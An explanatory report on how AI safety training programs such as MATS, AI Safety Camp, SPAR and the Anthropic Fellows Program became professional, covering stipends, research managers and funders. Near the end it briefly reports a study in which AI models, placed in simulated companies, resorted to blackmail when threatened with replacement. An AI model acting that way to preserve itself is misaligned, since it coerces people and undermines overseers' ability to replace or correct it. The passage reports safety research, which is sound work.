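# How entry programs into AI safety research became professional after 2023

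## What professionalization means for AI safety entry programs

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm that their makers neither intend nor know how to prevent. Some of the work is experimental, such as examining the inside of a trained model to learn how it arrives at its answers, or testing safeguards that should hold even if the model works against its operators. Other work is in mathematics, philosophy, law or policy. A large part of the field is called alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intended. The field is young. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, counts a few dozen people working full time on the risks of advanced AI in 2017 and over a thousand in 2025.

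Newcomers can enter AI safety research through a doctorate and then a job, as in most sciences, but many go through an entry program instead. These camps, bootcamps, fellowships and residencies run for a limited time and prepare people for AI safety work. They exist largely because supervisors are scarce. MATS, the largest of them, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that organisations lack senior researchers who can supervise junior ones, so they hire very selectively and shut out promising people. Entry programs also exist because degrees take a long time. *AI Safety Research Camp*, the founders' original proposal for an early program called AI Safety Camp, offered people who were unsure about research a way to try it without spending years on a PhD or master's degree.

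Until about 2023, volunteers or a few organisers ran most entry programs. By late 2026 the main ones had permanent staff, tests for applicants, published career statistics and large institutional backers. "Professionalization" is a reasonable but loose word for that change, and comparing a program from each end of the period is the easiest way to show what it means here.

### A camp run by volunteers

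AI Safety Camp began when Linda Linsefors went to a conference in London in November 2017 to find people to do research with. A few others joined through a Facebook group and a sign-up form. Five months later, according to AI Safety Camp's later account, five teams spent ten days working in a hostel on Gran Canaria. The organisers had first booked a holiday flat for twelve, but 32 people applied, so they booked the whole hostel instead. They invited every applicant to an interview and accepted 25, of whom 21 could come.

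There were no teachers, and participants proposed the research topics and formed teams around the most popular ones. The organisers wrote to senior researchers for advice, but many replied slowly, and the teams ended up looking for advisers on their own. The event cost €11,572, not counting some items the organisers paid for themselves, and the money went through the bank account of Effective Altruism Netherlands. By the end, most of the organisers were too tired to think about a second camp, and some participants took over and planned the next one, in Prague.

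AI Safety Camp later moved online and now runs about once a year for about three months. "Research leads" each bring a project and choose teammates, who can work on it alongside a degree or a day job. The organisers rely on small grants and donations. For a fundraiser, the camp budgeted two versions of an edition. The cheap version, at $58,000, covered pay for two organisers for four months and nothing for participants. The normal version, at $313,000, covered pay for three organisers for six months and $185,000 in stipends (fixed living allowances, not salaries) of $1,000 to $1,500 per participant.

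AI Safety Camp's funding was insecure. Some of its grants had come from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022, and the organisers froze $255,000 in case the bankruptcy estate reclaimed it. Linsefors and her colleague Remmelt Ellen then ran the ninth edition as volunteers. Before the eleventh edition, the camp told donors that $40,000 would support two organisers and 25 projects, but that $15,000 would not be enough for a full edition.

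### MATS, from a student project to a cohort of 120

MATS, originally the ML Alignment Theory Scholars program, started in late 2021 as a part-time project of Stanford students under the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI). For a six-week trial, SERI asked the discussion leaders of an online reading course to recommend promising participants, interviewed them, and paid them for ten hours a week. Each participant explained and extended an existing piece of alignment research. One researcher, Evan Hubinger, read the results and decided who would go on to two months of original work. Ryan Kidd, one of the five people in the pilot and now co-executive director of MATS, told the podcaster Jacob Haimes that it was "pretty informal".

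MATS was professional too, though in a different way from the camp. It paid people from the first week. It had a mentor, an established researcher who supervises a newcomer's project, usually while holding a job elsewhere. It also had a grant from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, the largest known funder of these programs. The foundation gave $1,008,127 for the second round, according to its grant page, *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program*.

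The reasoning behind that second round explains a good deal of what followed. Kidd, Warlop and Oliver Z (2022), in *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, took mentor time as the limiting constraint and set out to build a "mentor-centered" program. Each mentor wrote the questions that applicants had to answer, and could leave at any point. The organisers preferred to risk rejecting a strong applicant over admitting a weak one. They also believed that many capable people stayed out of the field for mundane reasons, such as having no contacts, no peers to talk to, too little money or little appetite for risk, and they met these with $22,000 per person, free housing and a shared office in Berkeley. MATS's *Summer 2022* gives the size of this first full-scale program as 31 fellows and 7 mentors. ("Fellow" is the current word for a participant; older MATS documents have "scholar".)

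AI Safety Camp and MATS dealt with the shortage of senior researchers' time in opposite ways. AI Safety Camp did without that time, and its organisers count not competing for it as a strength. MATS arranged everything around it. This is expensive, because if a mentor has only an hour or two a week for each fellow, other people must find the flats, sort the applications and notice when a project has stalled.

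MATS's *Summer 2026* announced a twelve-week program with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, some of them from Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the non-profit Redwood Research. One mentor or a small team leads each "stream", which has its own topic. Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and most also meet weekly with a research manager, a MATS employee who helps them plan, keep to schedule and get past obstacles. MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 computing budget, plus housing, meals and travel. The entire first AI Safety Camp cost about $14,000 at the exchange rate of the time, a little less than one of these stipends.

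### Five markers

In this report, an entry program is professionalized to the extent that it pays its participants, employs specialised staff, selects applicants by a standard procedure, publishes figures on what participants do afterward, and has institutional sponsors. A program can have some of these features without having all of them.

How much time people can give depends on pay. AI Safety Camp's participants fit research around a job, while MATS expects 40 hours a week. Specialised staff run the program as their occupation. In 2018 volunteers interviewed the applicants and booked the hostel in their spare time, but by 2026 research management was a job that people changed careers to do. One research manager at MATS spent seven years as a data analyst for the Seattle Mariners baseball team and switched after taking courses in AI safety and joining AI Safety Camp.

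Selection is standardised when applicants take the same tests regardless of who will supervise them. Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023) report that in the summer of 2023, MATS mentors mostly screened applicants with their own questions and tasks. Acceptance rates ranged from 0%, for a mentor who found nobody good enough, to 31%. By December 2026, MATS had added a common stage before mentor review. All applicants took a 20-minute reasoning test, and those applying to do experimental work also took standardised assessments of coding and research judgement. Mentors still rank the applicants who pass this stage.

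Both old and new programs have published outcome figures. A month after the Gran Canaria camp, its organisers reported that at least two participants had changed their career plans towards AI safety. They later commissioned an outside study from Arb Research. *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* estimated that 5–10% of participants plausibly become AI safety researchers. Programs have more recently begun to feature a placement rate prominently, meaning the share of former fellows whom the program counts as working in the field. MATS puts its rate, 75% for fellows from before 2026, on its front page.

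Sponsorship is also a matter of degree, since AI Safety Camp has had institutional grants too. Programs differ in whether their organisers can count on the next grant. Organisers who cannot will find it hard to keep staff, and without staff it is hard to keep running the tests and follow-up surveys. The markers of professionalization therefore tend to appear together, although they do not have to.

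### Growth is something else

The five markers of professionalization do not include the number of participants. AI Safety Camp's ninth edition had 150 participants, more than MATS had in the summer of 2026, and two unpaid organisers ran it. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, pairs early-career people with experienced researchers for three months of remote work, at 5 to 20 hours a week. By the time Kairos, a newly founded organisation, took it over, SPAR had reached its fifth round and shown that a part-time program can run without stipends. The MATS pilot had only five fellows, but it already offered pay and had a foundation's support.

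Size pushes programs towards formality, because a few volunteers can interview 32 applicants but not several thousand. That pressure has grown. Kairos and Constellation, which runs a research centre and fellowships in Berkeley, estimated that programs would train around 2,000 AI safety research fellows in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours. The whole field had little more than half that many full-time people in 2025.

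### Wilensky's sequence

Sociologists define professionalization more strictly. In *The Professionalization of Everyone?*, Wilensky (1964) examined the histories of eighteen occupations and found a typical sequence: people start doing the work full time, training schools open, practitioners form an association, the state begins to license them, and the association adopts a formal code of ethics.

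AI safety has clearly taken the first step. It has also taken the second in its own way, since many of its best-known schools are outside universities. MATS, for example, has to tell applicants that it is not part of UC Berkeley and cannot give them student cards. The field has gone little further in the sequence. It has conferences and societies, but no association decides who may practise, no state licenses AI safety researchers, and no common code of ethics binds them. The rules that do exist are more like an employer's rulebook. In the conversation with Haimes, Kidd credited MATS's survival partly to having a human resources department and a community health policy when other young projects found such things restrictive.

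Formally, AI safety research is open to anyone. According to Larkin's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), most of the programs it lists ask for neither a PhD nor earlier publications in machine learning. Unlike doctors, researchers need no licence, so someone whom every fellowship has turned down may still publish and get hired. How much that freedom is worth in practice depends on how employers treat a fellowship place.

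Wilensky would probably have objected to the five markers. He thought that people used "professionalization" too freely, for any increase in specialisation, objective standards or certification, and that a profession was defined mainly by autonomous expertise and an ideal of service. By that test, the markers describe how organisations matured, but not whether the researchers who pass through them gained any independence. In a later comment on the paper in *This Week's Citation Classic*, however, Wilensky (1980) suggested that future occupational groups would combine professional and bureaucratic elements. That description fits AI safety in 2026 rather better than the five steps do.

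### Chronology, 2023 to December 2026

Professionalization sped up after 2023, but it had begun earlier. Pay and foundation money were in place in 2021. For the winter 2022–23 cohort, SERI listed 17 mentors when it opened applications, and MATS introduced its first team of support staff. In later years, cohorts grew, common tests were introduced, research management became a distinct job, and the range of programs widened. Informal programs continued alongside these.

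- Summer 2023: MATS had 461 applicants and took 60 fellows into its main research phase, with 15 mentors. Five coaches supported them, and Rocket and colleagues announced that the coaches would take on research management as well.
- Winter 2023–24: MATS had 63 fellows and 20 mentors, according to Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues. In the same season AI Safety Camp was organising its ninth edition without funds and warned that it might be the last.
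- April to July 2024: MATS formalised research management in London, with a team of two, for its extension phase, a further funded period for fellows who continue after the main program.
- Summer 2025: the cohort grew to 98 fellows and 57 mentors, and 115 people applied to be mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2025*.
- January to April 2026: the eleventh camp ran online, with teams forming around projects that the organisers had selected beforehand, as AI Safety Camp (2025) had announced. For the twelfth, AI Safety Camp asked donors for up to $126,000 to cover basic costs.
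- June to August 2026: MATS held its largest program up to then, the one with 120 fellows.
- September to December 2026: MATS ran its first autumn cohort, as part of a move to three fellowships a year, and added tracks for biosecurity and for people who found or build organisations.
- November 2026: Larkin's map included a MATS residency of 6 to 24 months that pays a salary instead of a stipend, and a paid residency at Anthropic for established technical leaders. It also gave the dates for team applications to the next AI Safety Camp, 13 to 29 November.
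- December 2026: MATS was due to open applications for summer 2027 on the 17th. By then it had already chosen the winter cohort, which MATS scheduled for 19 January to 10 April 2027.

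## Paid fellows and research managers

MATS paid its participants from the first week, and most of the large full-time programs now pay theirs, but on quite different terms. In an unpaid program, fellows cover their own living costs, and the organisers refund at most expenses such as travel. SPAR, a part-time program, was unpaid at first. A stipend does not make the recipient an employee. When the AI company Anthropic launched its Fellows Program, it told applicants that it would not formally employ them, although it expected them to work 40 hours a week. Salaried fellows have an employment contract, and usually paid leave and a notice period.

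Programs can switch between salaries and stipends. In winter 2026, ERA, a research fellowship in Cambridge, England, paid its fellows a salary of £34,125 a year, pro rata for eight weeks, and provided free accommodation, according to Mansoura University's *The Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship (Winter 2026)*, a notice to prospective applicants. For the round that starts in January 2027, ERA offers a stipend of £10,000 for ten weeks. This raises monthly pay from about £2,800 to about £4,300, but ERA no longer lists accommodation among the benefits, and rent may take up much of the increase. MATS pays stipends to its fellows and salaries to the residents in its longer program.

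### What fellows earn

MATS and Constellation quote pay by the month, Constellation in *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*. Anthropic quotes a weekly rate. The British programs ERA, LASR Labs and Pivotal Research quote a sum for the whole round. At LASR Labs, teams of three or four write a paper together, and Pivotal Research is a nine-week fellowship in London. In the table, 52 weeks count as twelve months.

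| Program and round | Pay as advertised | Per month | Also provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, September to December 2026 | $5,000 a month | $5,000 | Housing, meals, travel, $8,000 a month for computing |
| Astra, run by Constellation, September 2026 to February 2027 | $8,400 a month | $8,400 | Shared meals, up to $15,000 a month for computing |
| Anthropic Fellows, May and July 2026 | $3,850 a week | about $16,700 | About $15,000 a month for computing |
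| Anthropic Fellows in economics and policy, January 2027 | $4,615 a week | about $20,000 | Workspace in San Francisco |
| LASR Labs, January to April 2027 | £15,000 for 13 weeks | £5,000 | Food, office, flights |
| ERA, from January 2027 | £10,000 for 10 weeks | about £4,300 | Meals in working hours, travel, visa support |
| Pivotal Research, February to April 2026 | £6,000–8,000 for 9 weeks | about £2,900–3,900 | Meals, help with accommodation and computing |

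In 2026, Anthropic paid fellows in Britain £2,310 a week, or about £10,000 a month, which is twice what LASR Labs will pay in 2027. Anthropic's 2027 rate is higher, but Anthropic advertised it for economics and policy and may pay fellows in other areas differently. LASR Labs has raised its own stipend by more than a third in one step, from the £11,000 that *Apply to LASR Labs by March 30th!* (Nawab, 2026) advertised for the round from July to October 2026.

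MATS pays less in cash than the other two American programs, but it houses its fellows, which is worth a lot in Berkeley. The benefits of Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* include shared meals and help finding a job afterward, but not housing. MATS also went against the upward trend by cutting its stipend from $40 an hour in summer 2023, or $6,400 for four full weeks, to $30 the following winter. Three years later, its fellows still receive less cash than the summer 2023 cohort did.

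### Who can afford to take part

The case for paying fellows is that an unpaid full-time program selects partly for people who can afford to go without income. Someone with rent due and no savings cannot spend ten weeks trying out a new career without pay, even if they might be good at it.

Before the cut, MATS asked former fellows for the lowest stipend they would have accepted. The average was $2,160 a month, or $3,486 excluding those who would have come without a stipend. The new rate of $4,800 a month would have been enough for 85% of them. MATS then asked some of those who had named low figures to explain, and they mentioned savings, other funding, jobs to go back to, and the free housing and food. This fits the argument fairly well, because the people who could manage on little often had some financial security.

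It is still weak evidence because, as MATS itself noted, the survey could reach only people who had accepted the stipend, not those who stayed away because it was too low. MATS had heard of one person who would have applied if the stipend had not been cut. The cut also made room for about 18 more fellows. With a fixed budget, a higher stipend can let more people afford to take part, but it leaves fewer places.

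Anthropic's rates are far above basic living costs and make more sense as compensation for a lost salary. The company aimed its pilot mainly at mid-career technical professionals. Many MATS fellows also had well-paid alternatives. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues) found that 41% of that summer's cohort might otherwise have worked at a technology company. A stipend of $16,700 a month makes it easier for such people to move into safety research. It doesn't help people who lack the right to work in the US, the UK or Canada, because Anthropic requires fellows to have it already and does not sponsor visas. Constellation, LASR Labs and ERA pay much less but help with visas.

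Stipends also run out. Fellows in the winter 2023–24 cohort reported that funding was a bigger obstacle to an AI safety career at the end of the program than at the start. ERA partly addresses this by offering its strongest fellows funded full-time positions of six months or more.

### Pay and motivation

A program that pays well will attract some applicants who want the job more than they care about the mission, and they may later leave for better-paid work on making AI more capable. In a comment on Kairos (2026), which announced the organisation's expansion, one reader asked how Kairos would make sure that the people it trained did not end up helping AI companies move faster. Another reader, who runs a university AI safety group, replied that Kairos screens hard for people who care how AI turns out.

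There are some grounds for the worry. Built In promises "a Shot at an AI Career" in the headline of *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* and doesn't mention safety there. Anthropic looks for fellows who want to reduce catastrophic risks and would also be interested in a full-time job at the company. An applicant who wanted only the job would have reason to claim an interest in reducing risks too.

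The best direct evidence on the other side comes from MATS mentors, who rated how strongly their fellows cared about good outcomes from AI. In summer 2023, when the stipend was $40 an hour, the average rating was 8.9 out of 10. A 10 meant good outcomes were a fellow's main motive by far, and a 5 meant the fellow might switch if the work became too inconvenient. But the mentors had chosen these fellows themselves, and not every mentor answered. The ratings also cover only people who got in, so they can't show whether pay changed the pool of applicants.

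MATS's pay cut is a crude test of whether people apply for the money. MATS cut its hourly rate by a quarter between summer 2023 and the next winter, and applications fell only from 461 to 429. A larger drop would have been likely if many people had been applying for the money. Constellation ran its own fellowship in Berkeley that winter at the same hourly rate, so competition may explain even the small fall. Still, $30 an hour was comfortable pay for many applicants, and the result is weak evidence about what happens at three times that rate.

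Weaker applications can also surge without high pay. SPAR, which built its reputation without offering stipends, received 6,000 applications for one round in 2026, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Kairos found many more low-quality applications than before, but strong applications had also increased, though more slowly. Many applicants said recent AI news had prompted their interest.

One former MATS fellow, who would have come without a stipend, thought pay could attract the right people and told MATS that the money was a credible sign of "a serious programme" whose organisers expected serious applicants. An experienced engineer may well take an unpaid offer to mean that the organisers expect students.

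### What a research manager does

Programs also began to pay research managers to support the fellows throughout a project, starting with its plan. At MATS in summer 2023, each fellow had to submit a plan halfway through the eight-week research phase, explaining which danger from AI the project addressed, how the research would reduce it, and what the fellow would do by when. Seven former fellows and a member of staff graded the plans. According to Rocket and colleagues, fellows tended to lose the most marks on explaining the danger and how the research would help, and did better on the practical part. A manager who is not an expert in the topic can still help here by asking what an experiment is for. Not every mentor welcomed the exercise, and some told their fellows to put the research first.

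Fellows then have regular meetings. Constellation gives each Astra fellow two a week, one with their mentor and one with a research manager. When MATS asked fellows in 2023 what had helped them in such meetings, the most common answers were career advice and help deciding which task to do first. Some had wanted help with procrastination, or someone to hold them to their commitments.

Managers also keep projects on schedule for milestones such as the ten-minute talk that closed the MATS research phase. Between milestones, they pass information between mentors and fellows. A mentor who sees a fellow for an hour a week may not realise that the fellow is stuck, and the fellow may not know that the mentor's priorities have changed. Kairos' *SPAR Research Manager*, a job advertisement from June 2026, lists duties including regular check-ins with mentors, help with scoping projects, and follow-up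 when mid-round feedback points to a problem.

In 2023, MATS coaches helped fellows communicate better with their mentors, while a separate community manager dealt with outright conflicts and with fellows in distress. About 15% of fellows accounted for most of the community manager's meetings.

At the end of the program, some fellows apply for an extension. In 2023 the MATS executive team decided who received one, based on the mentor's endorsement, the grade on the research plan and any outside funding the fellow had won. It accepted 25 of 33 applicants. Coaches could help fellows strengthen their applications but had no vote on them.

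Mentors therefore keep the parts of supervision that need research judgement. They choose their fellows, decide how much freedom to allow, spot technical mistakes and judge whether the work should continue. Managers take over much of the planning, reminding and career advice. The two roles partly overlap. Half of the fellows surveyed by Rocket and colleagues thought their mentor could have provided some of the value of the coaching if the mentor had time, and another 35% thought their mentor could have provided little or none of it. More than half doubted that their mentor would give them more time if they asked.

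### From confidential coaching to management

In 2023, MATS coaches were not allowed to share what fellows told them with mentors or anyone else who evaluated the fellows. The coaches' successors do not have this rule. Mentors decided who advanced and sometimes advised grantmakers, so fellows had an incentive to hide their difficulties from them. The rule made it safer for fellows to tell a coach instead.

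Each of the five coaches had twelve fellows, but the load was light. Over eight weeks, 49 fellows booked 197 meetings totaling 160 hours, or about four hours a week per coach. Ten fellows accounted for half of the hours.

By the end of the summer the coaches had concluded that the drawbacks of strict confidentiality were too great. Mentors wanted to know how their fellows were getting on, and coaches gave better advice when they understood what the mentor wanted. From winter 2023–24 the team worked with mentors directly and, with each fellow's consent, summarised the fellow's progress for them. Requiring consent protects fellows less than the old rule did, because a fellow who refuses to let the manager share something may worry about how the mentor will interpret the refusal. The change improved supervision at MATS but made fellows somewhat less candid, though nobody has measured by how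 much.

The team then grew faster than the cohorts. In November 2026 MATS had at least 26 research managers, which would mean fewer than five fellows per manager for a cohort of 120, the size of that summer's. The real load is probably higher because managers also support fellows in the extension phase, but it is well below the 2023 load of twelve fellows per coach.

### Managers for a low-cost program

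SPAR grew large by doing without this kind of support. Kairos, which runs it, had three staff in January 2026 and looked for programs that could add participants at little extra cost. SPAR grew fivefold under that strategy, which Kairos changed in February. By about September Kairos had 12 staff, and it planned to have 18 by the end of the year. It still wants SPAR to use staff time efficiently, but it has decided to stop keeping costs such as computing low and to hire research managers.

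Those managers will have a different job from managers at MATS. According to the June advertisement, the program has more than 400 fellows and 130 mentors per round, and individual conversations with fellows will be "brief", whereas MATS and Constellation hold weekly meetings. Kairos wants its managers above all to support newer or less experienced mentors. A manager at SPAR may have to make up for a mentor's lack of practice, rather than lack of time as at MATS. If that works, the program can draw on many people who could not supervise well alone.

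One reader of the expansion announcement warned Kairos to be ready to dismiss people if it grew too quickly, because otherwise it might become impossible to steer. Another thought it was starting too many things at once and overestimating how clearly it could tell success from failure in each.

### Why experienced managers are scarce

MATS has had research management in this form only since the winter of 2023–24, so almost nobody in AI safety can have done it for much more than three years. Constellation, ERA, Pivotal Research and Kairos now want the same people. In April 2026 Kairos argued that the field's largest gap had shifted from researchers to generalists, the people who run programs and organisations.

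The job also requires an unusual mix of abilities. Kairos asked for someone who could follow both technical and policy research, knew the main organisations, could keep track of many overlapping deadlines, and had the energy for many one-on-one conversations a day. People with these abilities have other job options. Programs can't easily use senior researchers instead, because they are also scarce and are needed as mentors.

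Pay is not a clear reason to become a research manager either. Kairos advertised the job at $130,000 to $190,000 a year. Anthropic pays its fellows $3,850 a week, a rate of about $200,000 a year, so a technically strong candidate could earn more as a fellow than as a manager of fellows. Managers may also not stay in the job. Kairos presented it partly as a route to later research or program roles, and the current chief of staff at MATS was once a research manager there.

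MATS has responded by hiring people with experience in other fields. Its managers include a former US diplomat, an actuary who built up an insurance pricing team, and a structural engineer who designed buildings to withstand earthquakes. One manager is a former MATS fellow. Several have managed people or projects for a decade or more but came to AI safety only recently, often through introductory courses. Presumably they know a good deal about getting projects finished but have to learn on the job how to judge which research is worth doing.

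### Do managers improve research?

Fellows like having research managers. According to MATS, fellows in winter 2023–24 rated their likelihood of recommending the service at 7.9 out of 10, the same score the previous cohort gave the confidential coaches. Mentors gave it 7.7. Averages like these make a service look slightly better than it is. The Net Promoter Score, which subtracts the percentage of people answering 6 or below from the percentage answering 9 or 10, was +23 among fellows and only +7 among mentors.

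MATS also asked how much time people had gained from having a research manager. The median fellow reported ten extra productive hours and the median mentor four, and both thought they had accomplished about 10% more. If the purpose is to save mentors' time, four hours over a whole program is not much. These figures are also guesses, because the respondents could not know how the same months would have gone without a manager.

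They also valued the service modestly, with a median of $1,000 among fellows and $3,000 among mentors. At the salaries Kairos advertised, a manager with five fellows in each of three cohorts a year would cost roughly $9,000 to $13,000 per fellow. This comparison is weak evidence because people are bad at pricing what they get for free. Medians also don't show how much the service was worth to the fellows who benefited most. In summer 2023 the median fellow valued coaching at $750, but the average was $3,705 because a few gave very high figures, including one of $40,000. Together with the ten fellows who used half of all the coaching hours, this suggests that managers matter a great deal to some people and very little to many. If so, a program might do better to concentrate managers' time on the fellows who need it than to give everyone the same weekly meeting.

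The closest thing to a measurement of the effect on the research itself is a comparison of the two MATS cohorts. Research plans received an average grade of 74 out of 100 under the coaches and a median grade of 76 under research management. Final presentations scored 86 in both cohorts, and mentors' support for continuing their fellows' research stayed at 8.1 out of 10. The change brought no visible improvement, but the mentors, the stipend and the admissions tests had also changed, and there was no comparison group without either kind of support.

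Published papers are a more objective measure, and some programs count them. Anthropic reports that over 65% of its fellows have published work from their fellowship, and LASR Labs had three papers at the main NeurIPS conference, a leading venue for machine learning, in 2025. But every LASR Labs team has both an experienced supervisor and management from the program's staff, so it is impossible to tell from the papers what each contributed. MATS could test the effect of its research managers at little expense. It has enough of them to randomly assign some fellows to weekly meetings with their manager and others to monthly ones, and it could ask outside researchers to grade the resulting papers without knowing which group each fellow was in.

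## Who pays for the programs: foundations, AI companies and governments

Stipends, housing and research managers make each place in a large program expensive. When Kidd asked donors in late 2025 to help MATS expand, he put the cost of one additional fellow at $40,800. Sponsors pay these costs, and the way they give the money affects their influence more than the amount does.

Foundations can give grants to programs that others run, and AI companies can set up their own. Companies, non-profits and government bodies can also let their researchers mentor in programs run by others, which takes staff time but requires no grant. Governments can pay for training, as Britain does for some doctorates.

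| Support | Topics | Admission | Publication | Hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant to a program | Indirect, through the kinds of program the funder will pay for | No say over individuals | Little | Indirect, if the funder also supports future employers |
| Company's own program | Company researchers propose the projects | Company sets the criteria | Company researchers supervise the work | Company can hire fellows it has seen at work |
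| Staff lent as mentors | Mentor chooses the stream's topic | Mentor ranks applicants | Mentor advises on the paper | Mentor can recommend fellows to an employer |
| Public money for doctorates | Government chooses the broad field | University decides | University rules apply | Little |

Lending staff is the cheapest way to sponsor a program, but it gives the sponsor considerable control. MATS advertised its autumn 2026 program with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, among others. A mentor from one of these companies works a few hours a week and decides what a stream will study and which applicants to prefer, while a foundation that gives MATS millions of dollars decides neither. However, MATS chooses the mentors, and by Kidd's count it accepted only 27% of those who applied to mentor in the winter 2026 program.

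### Coefficient Giving's grants

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, began funding MATS before the program had that name. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger dates the first grant to 2019. It provided $250,000 for a side project by some people at Stanford who wanted to create a summer program to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety.

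Grants to MATS grew with the program. Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* records two grants in June 2024 totaling $3,382,029, and two later grants totaling $2,321,550 for the winter 2024–25 cohort's research projects. MATS reportedly received another $23.6 million in May 2025, but that figure is less certain because Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, does not list the grant among its own for that spring.

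The same list, Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Global Catastrophic Risks"*, shows how many other programs depend on this money. Between April and June 2025, Good Ventures gave $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact (which runs introductory courses), $1.7 million to the PIBBSS summer fellowship, about $955,000 to the ML4Good bootcamps and $350,000 to a summer fellowship in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Open Philanthropy also recorded a 2025 grant of $2.3 million to ERA.

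Kairos then received $50 million for two years, which it described as one of the foundation's largest commitments to bringing people into AI safety. The money would pay for about 160 editions of the more expensive version of AI Safety Camp, but Kairos will spend it on a wider range of work, including SPAR, university groups, workshops, and an incubator for new organisations.

Coefficient Giving also supports many of the places where former fellows look for work. It increased its giving for technical AI safety research from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, after concluding that the field now lacked money and people more than promising research directions. Because the foundation pays for both training and research, programs can expect some of their fellows to find non-profit jobs. For the same reason, one foundation's view of which research is worthwhile affects people both when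 they train and when they apply for jobs.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the foundation steers its grantees. Kairos thanked it for "substantially shaping the strategy underlying our new plans", which is more than most organisations would say about a donor. But Kairos also gave its own reasons for the new strategy, such as better evidence that early-career fellows find useful work quickly. Berger warned against the "strategic funder" trap, in which a foundation thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees "almost like subcontractors". He probably means it, but an organisation funded entirely by one donor has good reason to find out what that donor wants before writing a proposal.

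The field is also small enough for personal ties to matter. Berger disclosed in a footnote that his wife joined MATS as a research manager in December 2025, after ten years as a data scientist at Uber. Nothing suggests that this affected a grant. But the tie makes independent evidence of MATS's results more valuable, because neither the funder nor the program is a disinterested judge of them.

### When a funder loses interest

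Good Ventures' list of grants includes a $916,374 "Exit Grant" to Non-Trivial, which runs programs for teenagers. An exit grant normally gives an organisation time to find other donors or close in an orderly way. Losing a careful foundation's support is therefore much less sudden than what happened to AI Safety Camp when FTX went bankrupt.

AI Safety Camp survived because two organisers could run an edition without pay. MATS could not do that, because it has dozens of salaried staff and its fellows have often left jobs or interrupted degrees to attend. Professionalization has made the large programs better at what they do but less able to survive without funding. If a big grant ended, MATS would have to cut cohorts or staff long before it was small enough for volunteers to run.

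Having a common funder adds a risk that no single program can manage. If Coefficient Giving decided that the field had enough junior researchers, MATS, ERA and PIBBSS could all shrink in the same year, leaving rejected applicants with fewer alternatives. Programs already change direction together. After Kairos argued for more generalists, it saw a major redirection of effort, including the new MATS track for founders. The programs may have changed direction because the argument was good or because they had the same funder, and it would be difficult to separate the two explanations.

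MATS has looked for other donors even though Kidd called it "well-funded by Coefficient Giving". One alternative is regranting, in which a charity gives individual experts a budget to award as they see fit. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* describes this as a fast and simple way to make early grants and cites Timaeus, a research organisation that started in 2023 with $143,000 from four such experts, including Kidd. Timaeus later merged with another organisation, Resolution, which then received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the foundation's largest AI safety grant so far. Small funders can evidently support an unfamiliar idea for its first year, but organisations that want to grow large still tend to end up with funding from Coefficient Giving.

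This dependence may weaken. Coefficient Giving raised over $200 million in 2025 from donors other than Good Ventures, about a fifth of all the funding it directed, although it still advises on where that money goes. It also accepts proposals from strangers. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026) forwarded the university's science faculty an invitation to propose projects that help new people enter the field. Berger expects the AI boom to produce many more philanthropists. Programs would then have more donors to ask, but those donors' fortunes might depend on the AI industry.

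### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic can pay for a program without asking a foundation. At its 2026 rates, four months of stipend and computing cost about $127,000 per fellow. That is roughly three times what an additional fellow costs MATS, though Anthropic's program is about five weeks longer.

Anthropic announced its fellowship program in late 2024 as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people. Its researchers had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators over the previous year, and the company had found that supporting newcomers sped up work on its own safety priorities. It also thought that many talented engineers wanted to move into the field but did not know how. Each fellow was supposed to write a paper as first or joint first author.

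Anthropic later shortened the fellowship to four months and began running several cohorts a year. By autumn 2026, more than 200 people had taken part. Constellation handles applications and interviews for Anthropic. Selection for the 2026 safety cohorts included references, technical assessments and a research discussion. Mentors at Anthropic then "pitch" their project ideas, and each fellow chooses one and develops it with the mentor.

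Some of the safety projects are on scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that may know more than their supervisors. In others, fellows build "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately give a fault in order to study it. Fellows can also work on security, on how models arrive at their answers, or on whether AI systems might have welfare.

Anthropic has used some of the fellows' results directly. One fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, after seeing only a few attacks. According to Anthropic, this became a key component of the protections for its more dangerous models. In another project, fellows tested 16 leading models in simulated companies, where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. Models from several developers, including Anthropic, resorted to harmful behaviour such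 as blackmail when threatened with replacement. Fellows can evidently publish unflattering findings under company sponsorship, at least when the findings concern a problem that the sponsor already wants people to take seriously.

The program's scope widened in 2026. The careers office at USC Viterbi (2026), an engineering school in Los Angeles, listed five tracks for it in September: safety, security, economics and policy, "ML systems and performance", and reinforcement learning. ML systems are the hardware and software that train and run models. Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding good attempts. Developers use it to make models safer and to make them more capable.

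WFH.team's *Anthropic Fellows Program, ML Systems & Reinforcement Learning*, a job board's copy of Anthropic's text, includes both safety and capabilities projects for these two tracks. Reinforcement learning fellows may build environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring, for safety-related work or to improve the capabilities of Claude, Anthropic's model, in a subject the fellow knows well. ML systems fellows may write a simulator for the chips that run AI workloads. The stipend is the same as the one safety fellows received in 2026.

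Anthropic also described the program for the May and July 2026 cohorts as "designed to accelerate AI safety research and foster research talent", while the aim of the newer reinforcement learning and ML systems tracks is "to foster AI research and engineering talent". It expects safety fellows to want to reduce catastrophic risks. For the newer tracks, it asks for people who want AI to be safe and beneficial for society, a broader criterion that almost any applicant could honestly claim to meet.

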